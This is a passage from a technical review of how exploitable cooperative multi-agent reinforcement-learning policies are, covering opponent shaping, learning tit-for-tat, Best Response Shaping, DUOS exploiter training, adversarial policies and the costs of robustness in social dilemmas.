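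In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SHAPER averaged −0.1 per step and its partners averaged −2.8. Two ordinary learners trained together earned −2.0 each, the payoff for mutual defection. SHAPER's partners would have earned at least 0.8 more per step by always defecting, so learning left them below their security value. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) had reported that an earlier version of the method exploited naive learners and more sophisticated algorithms near-optimally. In Khan and colleagues' comparison, that version's partners averaged −2.3.

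Their Coin Game result looks as dramatic, with 4.63 points per episode for SHAPER and −3.35 for its partner, but it is harder to interpret. An experienced agent can collect every coin before a beginner reaches any, so the beginner learns nothing. The score may partly measure this head start. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that a new learner can still improve against an ordinary pre-trained agent. They also found that an agent without memory did about as well as SHAPER. In their version of the game, a new coin appears as soon as a player takes one, so a coin lying under both players is a strong sign that one of them has just defected. An agent can use that sign to retaliate without memory.

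Influencing a learner doesn't always harm it. In a larger grid game, where players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact, SHAPER earned 22.4 and its partner 21.5, while two ordinary learners earned 5.6 each. In a two-player CleanUp-lite, the agents trained by Meulemans and colleagues got ordinary learners to do an unfair share of the cleaning, but those learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on whether it is compared with a fair split of the work or with what the learners earned with other partners.

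Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when a partner suddenly stops learning, by freezing its policy in the middle of a trial, after two episodes. SHAPER adapted by defecting against partners that had become cooperative, and averaged −0.8 while its partners averaged −2.0. A version that lost its memory between episodes did not adapt and averaged −1.25. The best policy against a learner is evidently not the best policy against the same agent once frozen, so an exploiter trained for one situation may do badly in the other.

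### A learning agent built to resist exploitation

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between the people who deploy the agents. Their agent, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), learns a cooperative policy from the sum of both players' rewards and a punishing policy from the negative of its partner's reward. After each 20-step episode, it compares how well the partner's recent actions fit a model of a partner that is also learning to cooperate and a flexible model fitted to whatever the partner did. If the flexible model fits clearly better, L-TFT punishes for one episode. A cutoff q between 0 and 1 sets how clear the difference must be, and an agent with q = 0.55 punishes more readily than one with q = 0.95.

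Clifton and Riché then built an exploiter for this test. It assumes a value of q, simulates L-TFT's test on its own behaviour, and acts selfishly whenever it predicts that the test won't detect it. The table gives average payoffs over 4,000 steps of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoff is −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

| Tested agent | Partner | Tested agent earns | Partner earns |
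|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving L-TFT | Forgiving L-TFT | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Forgiving L-TFT | Exploiter that assumes a forgiving L-TFT | −1.41 | −0.98 |
| Strict L-TFT | Forgiving L-TFT | −0.98 | −1.38 |
| Strict L-TFT | Exploiter that assumes a forgiving L-TFT | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| Strict L-TFT | Strict L-TFT | −1.28 | −1.20 |

Against the forgiving agent, the exploiter earned 0.13 more per step than a cooperative partner and reduced the agent's own reward by 0.30. Standard errors are as high as 0.1, so the gain could be chance, but the loss is more likely to be real. The strict agent avoids that loss but does worse when paired with a copy of itself, presumably because it sometimes punishes a cooperating partner.

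In longer runs, L-TFT and the exploiter settled into mutual cooperation, and Clifton and Riché conclude that L-TFT is vulnerable only over short horizons. This conclusion calls for caution because their exploiter plans no further than its next action and cooperates by design whenever it expects to be caught, so it isn't a best response to the learning rule. Averaging over a long game also makes early losses look small. A loss of 0.30 a step over 4,000 steps comes to 1,200 points, which is only 0.03 a step if the game lasts 40,000 steps and no further loss occurs. If L-TFT starts learning afresh with every new partner, it may lose those 1,200 points each time.

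An exploiter trained over complete learning histories, like those Lee and colleagues trained against their discovered update rule, can plan further ahead, but training it takes a lot of computation. In *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), one trial consists of 1,000 episodes of 100 moves, and every update of the SHAPER agent compares 100 candidates, so a single update uses at least ten million moves, even in a matrix game.

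### How much practice a partner gets

An ordinary exploiter can play millions of games against a copy of the tested policy, with no consequences for its mistakes. A real partner may have neither the copy nor the time, and its mistakes affect its actual payoff. In Clifton and Riché's experiments, a wrong guess about L-TFT's cutoff lost more than a right one gained. The exploiter gained 0.13 a step when it guessed correctly. When it assumed a forgiving agent and met a strict one, it earned −1.81 a step, 0.43 less than the −1.38 a cooperative partner earned in the same position. Clifton and Riché consider it too strong to assume that agents deployed by different people would know each other's cutoffs.

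The test with unlimited practice is still relevant because partners may meet the same policy many times. If a developer releases thousands of identical copies, a partner can use what it learns from one copy against the rest, or share it with other partners. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* similarly argues that if a strong program becomes popular, players start to imitate its style, which gives others a reason to look for ways to beat that style.

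*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* notes that people could exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. The two expert players in the equilibrium-search study scored 39.1% against DipNet, an earlier program that imitates human play. This was well above an equal share, despite their playing only five games with each country.

A test with limited practice would count what the partner loses while it learns. Let ρₖ be the partner's policy in its k-th game with the tested policy. Over N games, its average gain is

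Gain_N(π) = (1/N) Σ u₂(π, ρₖ) − u₂(π, κ)

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N. In expectation, this can't exceed the exploiter's gain with unlimited practice, and it is negative if the partner's experiments cost more than they earn.

Suppose that a partner doesn't know the threshold of the policy described earlier, which tolerates five defections and punishes the sixth with 13 rounds of defection. In its first game, the partner defects until the policy punishes it, keeps defecting throughout the punishment and for five more rounds, and then cooperates. With a discount factor of 0.96, it earns 2.96, compared with 3.00 for cooperating throughout. In every later game it stops after five defections and earns 3.37. It therefore gains from exploiting the policy only if they play more than one game. Its average gain per game over cooperating is −0.04 for one game, 0.16 for two and 0.33 for ten, compared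 with 0.37 for an exploiter that knew the threshold from the start.

The result depends on how the partner learns and what it knew beforehand, so both need to be reported. A partner may also have general experience without having met the tested policy. The in-context learner described above is an existing example. It learned from a wide range of strategies and could identify the one it faced within 100 rounds. Its return in a first meeting would estimate how much an experienced partner could take from an unfamiliar policy. However, it trained only on memory-one strategies, so it might not discover a threshold that depends on a count.

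Few-shot exploitability made the Diplomacy agents look safer as they trained. This measure limits how many samples the exploiter can take before each move rather than how much it can practice, and the exploiter doesn't improve from game to game. A developer worried about strangers could reasonably use it, but the strongest exploit found, which won 48% of games against six copies of the policy, is more relevant to partners that have time to study it.

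### Games with more than two players

In a group, exploitation depends on how many players are exploiting and whether they act together. Two of the games used by Souly and colleagues show this. In their Prisoner's Dilemma for several players, each player earns 2 points for every other player who cooperates, plus 1 point if it defects itself (leaving out any constant). In their Tragedy of the Commons, each player who cooperates loses 3 points, and everyone gains 5 points if enough players cooperate, which means at least three in a five-player game. In the table, the players who aren't defecting are unconditional cooperators.

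| Defectors among five players | Prisoner's Dilemma: each defector / each cooperator | Group total | Tragedy of the Commons: each defector / each cooperator | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 8 | 40 | none / 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 / 6 | 33 | 5 / 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 7 / 4 | 26 | 5 / 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 / 2 | 19 | 0 / −3 | −6 |

In the Tragedy of the Commons, a test with one exploiter would show a gain of 3 for the exploiter and no loss for the cooperators. Two exploiters would give the same figures. But suppose three copies of that exploiter played the same game, each having learned to defect while training alone. The benefit would disappear, and everyone would be worse off than under full cooperation. Three exploiters trained as a team could avoid this by having one member cooperate, which would earn the team 12 points and leave the other cooperators unharmed.

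A coalition isn't always a more dangerous exploiter than its members would be alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two separately trained exploiters would both defect and earn 7 points each, leaving the cooperators with 4. A pair that maximised its combined reward would cooperate, because it earns 16 points from mutual cooperation and only 14 from joint defection. Researchers therefore have to say whether several exploiters share a reward. They also have more cases to test with several exploiters. In Diplomacy, where the seven countries differ, one exploiter can take any of 7 seats, while two can take any of 21 pairs of seats.

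The table also shows why the group's total is a poor guide. In the Tragedy of the Commons it rises from 10 to 16 as two players stop contributing, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the group was doing better. Souly and colleagues found something similar in Snowdrift, where one player has to clear a road that everybody uses. Adding SHAPER agents raised the group's total because it became easier to leave the shovelling to one of the ordinary learners. A study therefore has to report the returns of exploiters and tested policies separately, for each possible number of exploiters. The usual way to plot this is a Schelling diagram, which shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of other players who cooperate. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses such diagrams for Cleanup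 and for Harvest, a game in which apples grow back more slowly when fewer apples remain nearby.

Punishment is less precise in a group. Suppose one of the five players in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects and another stops cooperating in response. The defector's payoff falls from 9 to 7, but the three players still cooperating also lose 2 points each. If they are reciprocal too and can't tell punishment from defection, they may also stop cooperating, until all five players earn 1 point. A single exploiter or mistake could therefore end cooperation among copies that would otherwise have cooperated indefinitely.

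*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) explains that in Harvest, a block of apples never regrows within the episode once players have picked all of it. A policy that answers greed by harvesting faster therefore destroys the supply for everyone. Cleanup and Harvest also have a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the player who fires it and 50 from the target, so a policy can punish one player and spare the rest. To use it well, the policy has to recognise who defected, which is hard in Cleanup because defecting mostly means staying away from the water.

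Souly and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on exploitation in larger groups. One SHAPER agent exploited its partners in every three-player game they tested, but did so less reliably with three or four partners, particularly in games where most of the group had to cooperate. In the three-player versions of those games, two SHAPER agents divided the roles, one cooperating and the other defecting, but they failed to coordinate in larger groups. All the partners were still learning, so these experiments did not measure how exploitable a frozen policy is.

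The Diplomacy and Liar's Poker exploiters faced several frozen copies, but only one exploiter played at a time, and those games are not social dilemmas in the sense used here. No published study seems to have trained an exploiter against frozen cooperative policies in Cleanup or Harvest with more than two players and reported what those policies lost. A natural first test would be the seven-player Cleanup in *Melting Pot 2.0*, with one to six exploiters and a separate score for each player.

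## Training cooperative policies against exploiters

When an exploiter finds a weakness, developers can train the policy against that exploiter to try to remove the weakness. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One trains the policy alongside a network that approximates the best response to it, so the policy can learn how its behaviour affects what an exploiter would do. The other adds each new exploiter to a growing population of training partners. Either way, the exploiters used in training can no longer serve as an independent test, and the policy may learn to avoid exploitation by cooperating less.

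### Best Response Shaping

Aghajohari and colleagues train their agent on a problem with two levels. The inner level finds the partner's best response to the agent, and the outer level chooses the agent that does best against it:

ρ*(π) = the ρ that maximises u₂(π, ρ)

π** = the π that maximises u₁(π, ρ*(π))

This resembles what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower responds. An ordinary selfish learner has no inner level because it treats its partner's current policy as fixed.

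In the earlier calculations, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.96, always cooperate earns 0 against a best response, win-stay-lose-shift 0.49, always defect 1, tit-for-two-tats 1.47 and tit-for-tat 3. The outer-level objective therefore ranks tit-for-tat above the other four. But it would rank the extortionate strategy with χ = 3 even higher, because that strategy averages 3.73 against a partner that gives in.

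Finding a new best response after every change to the agent would take too long, so the Coin Game version relies on the detective, the network described earlier that learns to respond to many policies. Each training iteration has the following steps:

1. Take one of the agent's last 512 versions, add a little random noise to its parameters, and let the detective play against it and learn to raise its own return.
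2. Let the current agent play against the detective and update the agent to raise the agent's return.
3. Let the agent play against an exact copy of itself and update it again.
4. Add the new version of the agent to the stored ones.

Before each move, the detective simulates 16 four-step continuations of the game for each of its four possible moves, to account for how the agent would react. In each simulation, the detective's player makes the given move and then plays randomly, while the agent follows its actual policy. The player's average return is the detective's estimate of the move's value. The detective then chooses a move based on the four averages and its recurrent memory of the game so far.

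If the agent retaliates quickly after a theft, the simulated return for stealing falls. Punishment that starts after the simulation ends would not affect the averages, so the detective would have to learn about it from its memory and its training games.

The agent's update in step 2 has two terms:

average of R₁ × Σ [∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇ log ρ(bₜ | π, sₜ)]

R₁ is the agent's return for the game, aₜ and bₜ are the moves of the agent and the detective at step t, sₜ is the state, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the agent's parameters. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes the agent's own moves more likely when they lead to high returns. The second term exists because the detective's moves depend on the agent's policy, and it changes the agent so that the detective becomes more likely to make the moves that gave the agent a high return.

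If the agent becomes slightly more likely to retaliate, stealing has a lower return in the simulations, so the detective steals less and the agent keeps more of its coins. Because of this effect, the second term pushes the agent towards more retaliation. The first term would reward retaliation only to the extent that it raised the agent's return within the games the agent played.

For the six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Aghajohari and colleagues replaced the detective with a tree search. The agent's update covers its moves on every branch of the tree, including those the searcher rejected. The rejected branches matter because the searcher may have avoided them to escape the agent's retaliation, and the threat of retaliation can be the reason for cooperation even if it is never carried out.

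Aghajohari and colleagues also tested a version without the stored agents or the added noise. It performed about as well on average, but its results varied more between runs. They caution that stored versions of one agent may not be diverse enough for more complex games. The method is limited to two players so far.

### Removing the self-play term

Step 3 rewards the agent for doing well against itself. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this is equivalent to giving both players the sum of their rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich used that summed reward to produce their unconditional cooperators, so the self-play term alone does not train the agent to resist exploitation.

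Training without it causes the opposite problem. In the six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, it produced the strategy of defecting first and then copying the partner, which Aghajohari and colleagues call cynic tit-for-tat. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when one player defected alone. There was no discounting. The best response to both strategies is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last, which gives the following returns:

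| Agent | Agent's return against a best response | Partner's return | Agent's return against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −8 | −5 | −6 |
| Cynic tit-for-tat | −7 | −7 | −12 |

Compared with tit-for-tat, the cynic scores 1 point more against a best response, because its partner must accept a defection in the first round to get cooperation started. It scores 6 points less against its own copy, because the two copies defect throughout. Training only against best responses therefore favors the cynic. Tit-for-tat is better if the self-play return counts for more than a sixth as much as the best-response return, and Aghajohari and colleagues found that agents trained with both terms learned it.

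Cynic tit-for-tat also looks better on the exploitability measures. Mutual cooperation is worth −6, so the best-response loss is 2 for tit-for-tat and 1 for cynic tit-for-tat. The exploiter gains 1 against either policy by defecting in the last round. A developer who looked only at these numbers would choose cynic tit-for-tat, even though it can't cooperate with itself.

When Aghajohari and colleagues calculated the returns exactly instead of sampling games, the agent without self-play learned an extortionate zero-determinant strategy. It also learned to extort in the Coin Game, where it earned a high return against the tree search. The tree search earned considerably less against this agent than against the full version. It still did better by cooperating a lot in exchange for a little cooperation than it would have by always defecting, so giving in was rational.

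The self-play term prevented this in the Coin Game, where the full agents cooperated with their own copies and the tree search. But the term rewards cooperation only with an exact copy, so how the agent treats other cooperators depends on what it happens to learn from its copies and the detective.

### Adding exploiters to the training population

Lee and colleagues developed DUOS, a trained update rule that changes an agent's policy after each match using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. They first trained the rule for 800 steps against copies of itself, selfish learners, a partner that almost always cooperates, and one that almost always defects. They then ran six rounds of exploiter training, in a scheme adapted from policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that repeatedly adds a best response to a population of policies.

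In each round, they froze the rule and trained an exploiter against it with the evolution strategy described earlier. The exploiter could see the agent's current policy before choosing its own for the next match. They then added this exploiter to the earlier ones and trained the rule for another 200 steps against a mixture of 30% self-play, 30% exploiters, 25% selfish learners and 15% fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

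To decide how often each exploiter should appear, Lee and colleagues recorded the returns of earlier versions of the rule against every exploiter so far. They then chose the mixture of exploiters that gave the best of those versions the lowest possible return. In a zero-sum game, this favours the exploiters that gain the most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploiters still learn to increase their own return, but the mixture favours those that do the most harm, even if they gain little.

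To test the finished rule, Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter against it for 300 iterations, twice as many as each exploiter had during the rule's training, and evaluated the exploiter on 1,024 lifetimes it had not trained on. They compared the finished rule with the version from before the exploiter rounds. One of the games was Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins a point if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

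| Game and measure | Before the exploiter rounds | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies, exploitability | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.232 (−0.292 to −0.171) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, exploitability | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.029 (−0.114 to 0.057) |
| Matching Pennies, tournament score | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.043 (0.022 to 0.065) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, tournament score | 2.162 | 2.182 | 0.020 (−0.151 to 0.191) |

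In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, exploitability fell by more than half after the exploiter rounds, and it fell in all ten runs. The rule also won all six of its tournament pairings, up from three. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma, there is no good evidence that the exploiter rounds helped. Exploitability fell in three of five runs, and the interval includes both complete removal of the weakness and an increase in exploitability of about half.

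One possible reason is that the rule was already hard to exploit in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before the exploiter rounds, a new exploiter earned only 0.106 points a round more against it than tit-for-tat did. Selecting exploiters by the harm they do may also have trained the rule against partners unlike a self-interested player.

Even the Matching Pennies result doesn't isolate the effect of the exploiters. The final rule had trained for 2,000 steps instead of 800, and the later training also added fixed strategies and a wider range of selfish learners. A fairer control would have trained for the same extra 1,200 steps with the same additions but no exploiters.

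Another weakness of PSRO is that training against more exploiters can leave a policy temporarily easier to exploit, so a developer who stops early may keep one of the bad versions. McAleer and colleagues illustrate this with a zero-sum game that has three strategies. The second beats the first by 1 point, and the third beats the second by 2. If the population contains only the first strategy, a best-responding opponent wins 1 point. PSRO then adds the second strategy and plays it all the time, because it is the best in the population, and the opponent can win 2 points by playing the third. A more cautious mixture of two thirds of the first strategy and one third of the second would limit the opponent to two thirds of a point.

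### When training teaches a policy to give in

A policy trained against a frozen exploiter learns to maximize its own reward, and it may do so best by letting the exploiter win. Lee and colleagues' results in Chicken suggest that this can happen. In their version, two players who swerve get 3 each, and two who drive straight get 0 each. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4.

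They tested two rules in Chicken, one trained only in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other trained in the same way in Chicken. The Prisoner's Dilemma rule had an exploitability of 0.020. The Chicken rule's was 0.885, close to the full point that a player can gain by driving straight at someone who always swerves. The Chicken rule still had the higher tournament score, 2.105 compared with 1.810. Against M-FOS, an opponent-shaping agent that usually drives straight, it earned 0.979 a round, close to the payoff for swerving, while the Prisoner's Dilemma rule did not swerve and earned 0.108.

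In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a defector protects a player and takes away the defector's profit. In Chicken, a player who drives straight at an aggressive opponent takes away the opponent's profit but also gives up its own point. Exploiter training rewards the policy for its own return, so the policy can reasonably learn to yield in Chicken. A policy meant to deter exploitation needs to learn how its responses affect the exploiter's choices. Best Response Shaping trains this directly by differentiating through the detective. DUOS freezes the exploiters' parameters while the rule trains, although the exploiters still react to the rule's current policy.

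The exploiter's objective also affects what its partner learns. In the small game with a sabotage move that Lauffer and colleagues use, an adversary rewarded only for harm always sabotages, so its partner has nothing to learn. If the adversary has to be rational in their sense, training ends with the partner choosing each of its two moves half the time, which guarantees it an expected payoff of at least 0.5 against any such adversary.

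They enforce the restriction by training each adversary with a separate agent, called a "manipulator". The adversary learns only to maximise its own reward with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to influence that training so that the adversary does badly with the real partner. The adversary therefore never learns to sabotage its own interests, which makes its attacks more useful for training than those of an adversary rewarded directly for causing harm.

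### Why the final test needs a new exploiter

A policy trained against exploiters may resist those exploiters and still have other weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues found this in the game where an adversary tries to stop a runner. When they trained the runner further against the adversary that had beaten it, that adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained new adversaries against the hardened runners, and these won at least as often as the original adversary had. The original adversary made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it.

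Developers who tested only against the original adversary would have reported a large improvement, even though the runner was no less vulnerable to newly trained adversaries. The same problem can easily arise in a social dilemma. A policy trained against an exploiter that steals every coin may learn to punish only long runs of theft, and a new exploiter could then steal occasionally without being punished. Testing with the old exploiter would not reveal this weakness.

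Czempin and Gleave suspected that the hardened policies had not been trained against enough different adversaries. They trained a main agent against a population of separately initialised opponents that were learning to beat it, then attacked the frozen agent with new adversaries. One of their two zero-sum games was Laser Tag, where two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a light beam. Agents trained for 25 million steps and adversaries for up to 50 million.

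On average, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps to start beating an agent trained by ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating an agent trained with 80 opponents. The adversaries' average return against the self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps, so with enough adversary training, the agents trained with 80 opponents looked more exploitable than the others. Czempin and Gleave attribute the fall to unstable adversary training, which would mean that the later results understate how exploitable the self-play agents were.

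The defence therefore made exploitation slower but did not prevent it. It also required 81 times as much training experience as a single agent, since each of the 80 opponents trained for as long as the main agent. Czempin and Gleave argue that the delay can still be useful if the attacker has limited access to the policy or limited computing power. In their second game, where one player tries to mislead the other about which of two landmarks is the target, two opponents worked as well as 16. They suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, which is unknown for a game like Cleanup.

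Later results on adversarial training are mixed. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) offers a defence that provably converges to the most robust policy under its assumptions. The defence uses timescale separation, meaning that one of the two learners adapts much faster than the other, and it produced policies that were harder to exploit in simulated sumo wrestling. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retraining a policy against fixed attackers in StarCraft II was a poor defence, and that robustness collapsed against retrained attackers when the density of adversaries changed.

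The nearest evidence from a cooperative setting is *Learning to Contest*, which trains six agents to share a resource. At every step, each agent either claims the resource or yields. A single claimer takes all of it, but several claimers waste part of it and split the rest. The study measures exploitation as a free-rider's share divided by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means the free-rider took everything. A newly trained exploiter scored between 1.90 and 2.24, depending on how much contesting wasted, against cooperators that had trained with a partner that always claimed. It scored between 1.20 and 1.51 against cooperators that had trained with a growing population of learned exploiters.

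The remaining exploiter stole near the end of the game, as the best response to tit-for-tat does when the game's length is known. Its behaviour was recorded at two of the waste levels. There it almost never claimed in the first three quarters of the game, but claimed about 65% of the time in the last quarter, when the cooperators had little time left to retaliate.

The new exploiters in these studies are usually trained from a new random starting point. Lee and colleagues trained their test exploiter with the same evolution strategy and the same information as the exploiters in the training population, and Czempin and Gleave used PPO for both the training opponents and the test adversaries. If a weakness is hard to find with the method used in both training and testing, the policy could keep it throughout training and still pass the test.

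### What resistance to exploiters costs

A policy may become harder to exploit by cooperating less with harmless partners. Gleave and colleagues found a comparable loss of performance in a competitive game. When they retrained a runner only against the adversary, it lost its ability to play against a normal opponent. A version trained against both did better, but the normal opponent still won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% before the defence.

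Czempin and Gleave describe a study by Kuutti and colleagues that trained driving policies against several adversarial drivers. The study added a penalty for departing too far from the original policy, because a policy that is optimal against adversaries might drive badly among ordinary cars. The self-play term in Best Response Shaping similarly encourages the agent to keep cooperating while it learns to retaliate.

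In *Learning to Contest*, agents trained with a method called SOTO claimed the resource constantly. Nobody could exploit them, but they wasted between 30% and 90% of the resource even when no exploiter was present. Agents trained with another method, GGF, learned to yield, which wasted nothing but let a single exploiter take everything. Agents trained against learned exploiters, with an objective that rewarded both a high average and an even split, kept 98% of the resource when everyone cooperated and between 83% and 96% with an exploiter present. Giving methods like SOTO and GGF the same adversarial training did not solve their problems.

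These results show that a policy can be made robust without giving up much, but this game makes that unusually easy. When nobody claims the resource, the rules give it to the agent that has received the least, so cooperators can share fairly by doing nothing. In Cleanup, by contrast, somebody has to clean the water, and a policy that has learned to guard against exploiters could stop doing so.

In the DUOS tournament, the average score in the Prisoner's Dilemma barely changed with exploiter training, which is some evidence that the training did not reduce cooperation with unfamiliar learners. But the rule did not cooperate reliably with them with or without that training. Mutual cooperation earns 3 a round and mutual defection earns 1. After the exploiter rounds, the rule earned 2.93 with copies of itself, including copies from other training runs, but only 1.93 with SHAPER and 1.28 with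 an opponent-modelling version of POLA. It also exploited a selfish learner until the learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and the rule in only 16%. A rule that resists exploitation in this way may be a poor partner for anyone who has not learned to resist exploitation.

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they fall into the alternating defections described earlier until another mistake breaks the pattern. A forgiving version that sometimes cooperates after a defection can recover sooner, but too much forgiveness makes it exploitable. The table shows the effect with the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.96. The exploitability figures assume no mistakes, and the last column assumes that each player's intended move goes wrong 1% of the time.

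| Chance of forgiving a defection | Exploiter's gain | Best-response loss | Return against a copy, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 0 | 0 | 2.79 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 2.96 |
| 1/3 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 2.97 |
| 1/2 | 0.29 | 1.04 | 2.98 |

Forgiving defections does not make a policy more exploitable until the chance of forgiving each one reaches about 31%. Below that limit, cooperating is still the partner's best response, and forgiving a quarter of defections recovers most of the payoff that would otherwise be lost to mistakes. Just above it, the partner gains a little by defecting every other round, and the tested policy loses much more. One of Lee and colleagues' training partners, a generous tit-for-tat policy, forgives one defection in three, which is slightly too many at this discount factor.

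The first two rows are the same for an exploiter. Training against exploiters therefore discourages forgiveness above the limit but gives the policy no reason to forgive below it. That reason has to come from other training games, such as self-play with occasional mistakes. Aghajohari and colleagues add noise to the agents that the detective trains against, but in self-play the agent's partner is an exact copy. They report no tests with partners that make mistakes.

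Clifton and Riché's strict learning tit-for-tat similarly earned less with its own copy than the forgiving version did. Researchers could measure this trade-off directly by training a policy in stages to resist exploitation. At each stage, they would train a new exploiter and plot its gain against the policy's return with copies of itself and with unfamiliar cooperators that sometimes make mistakes.
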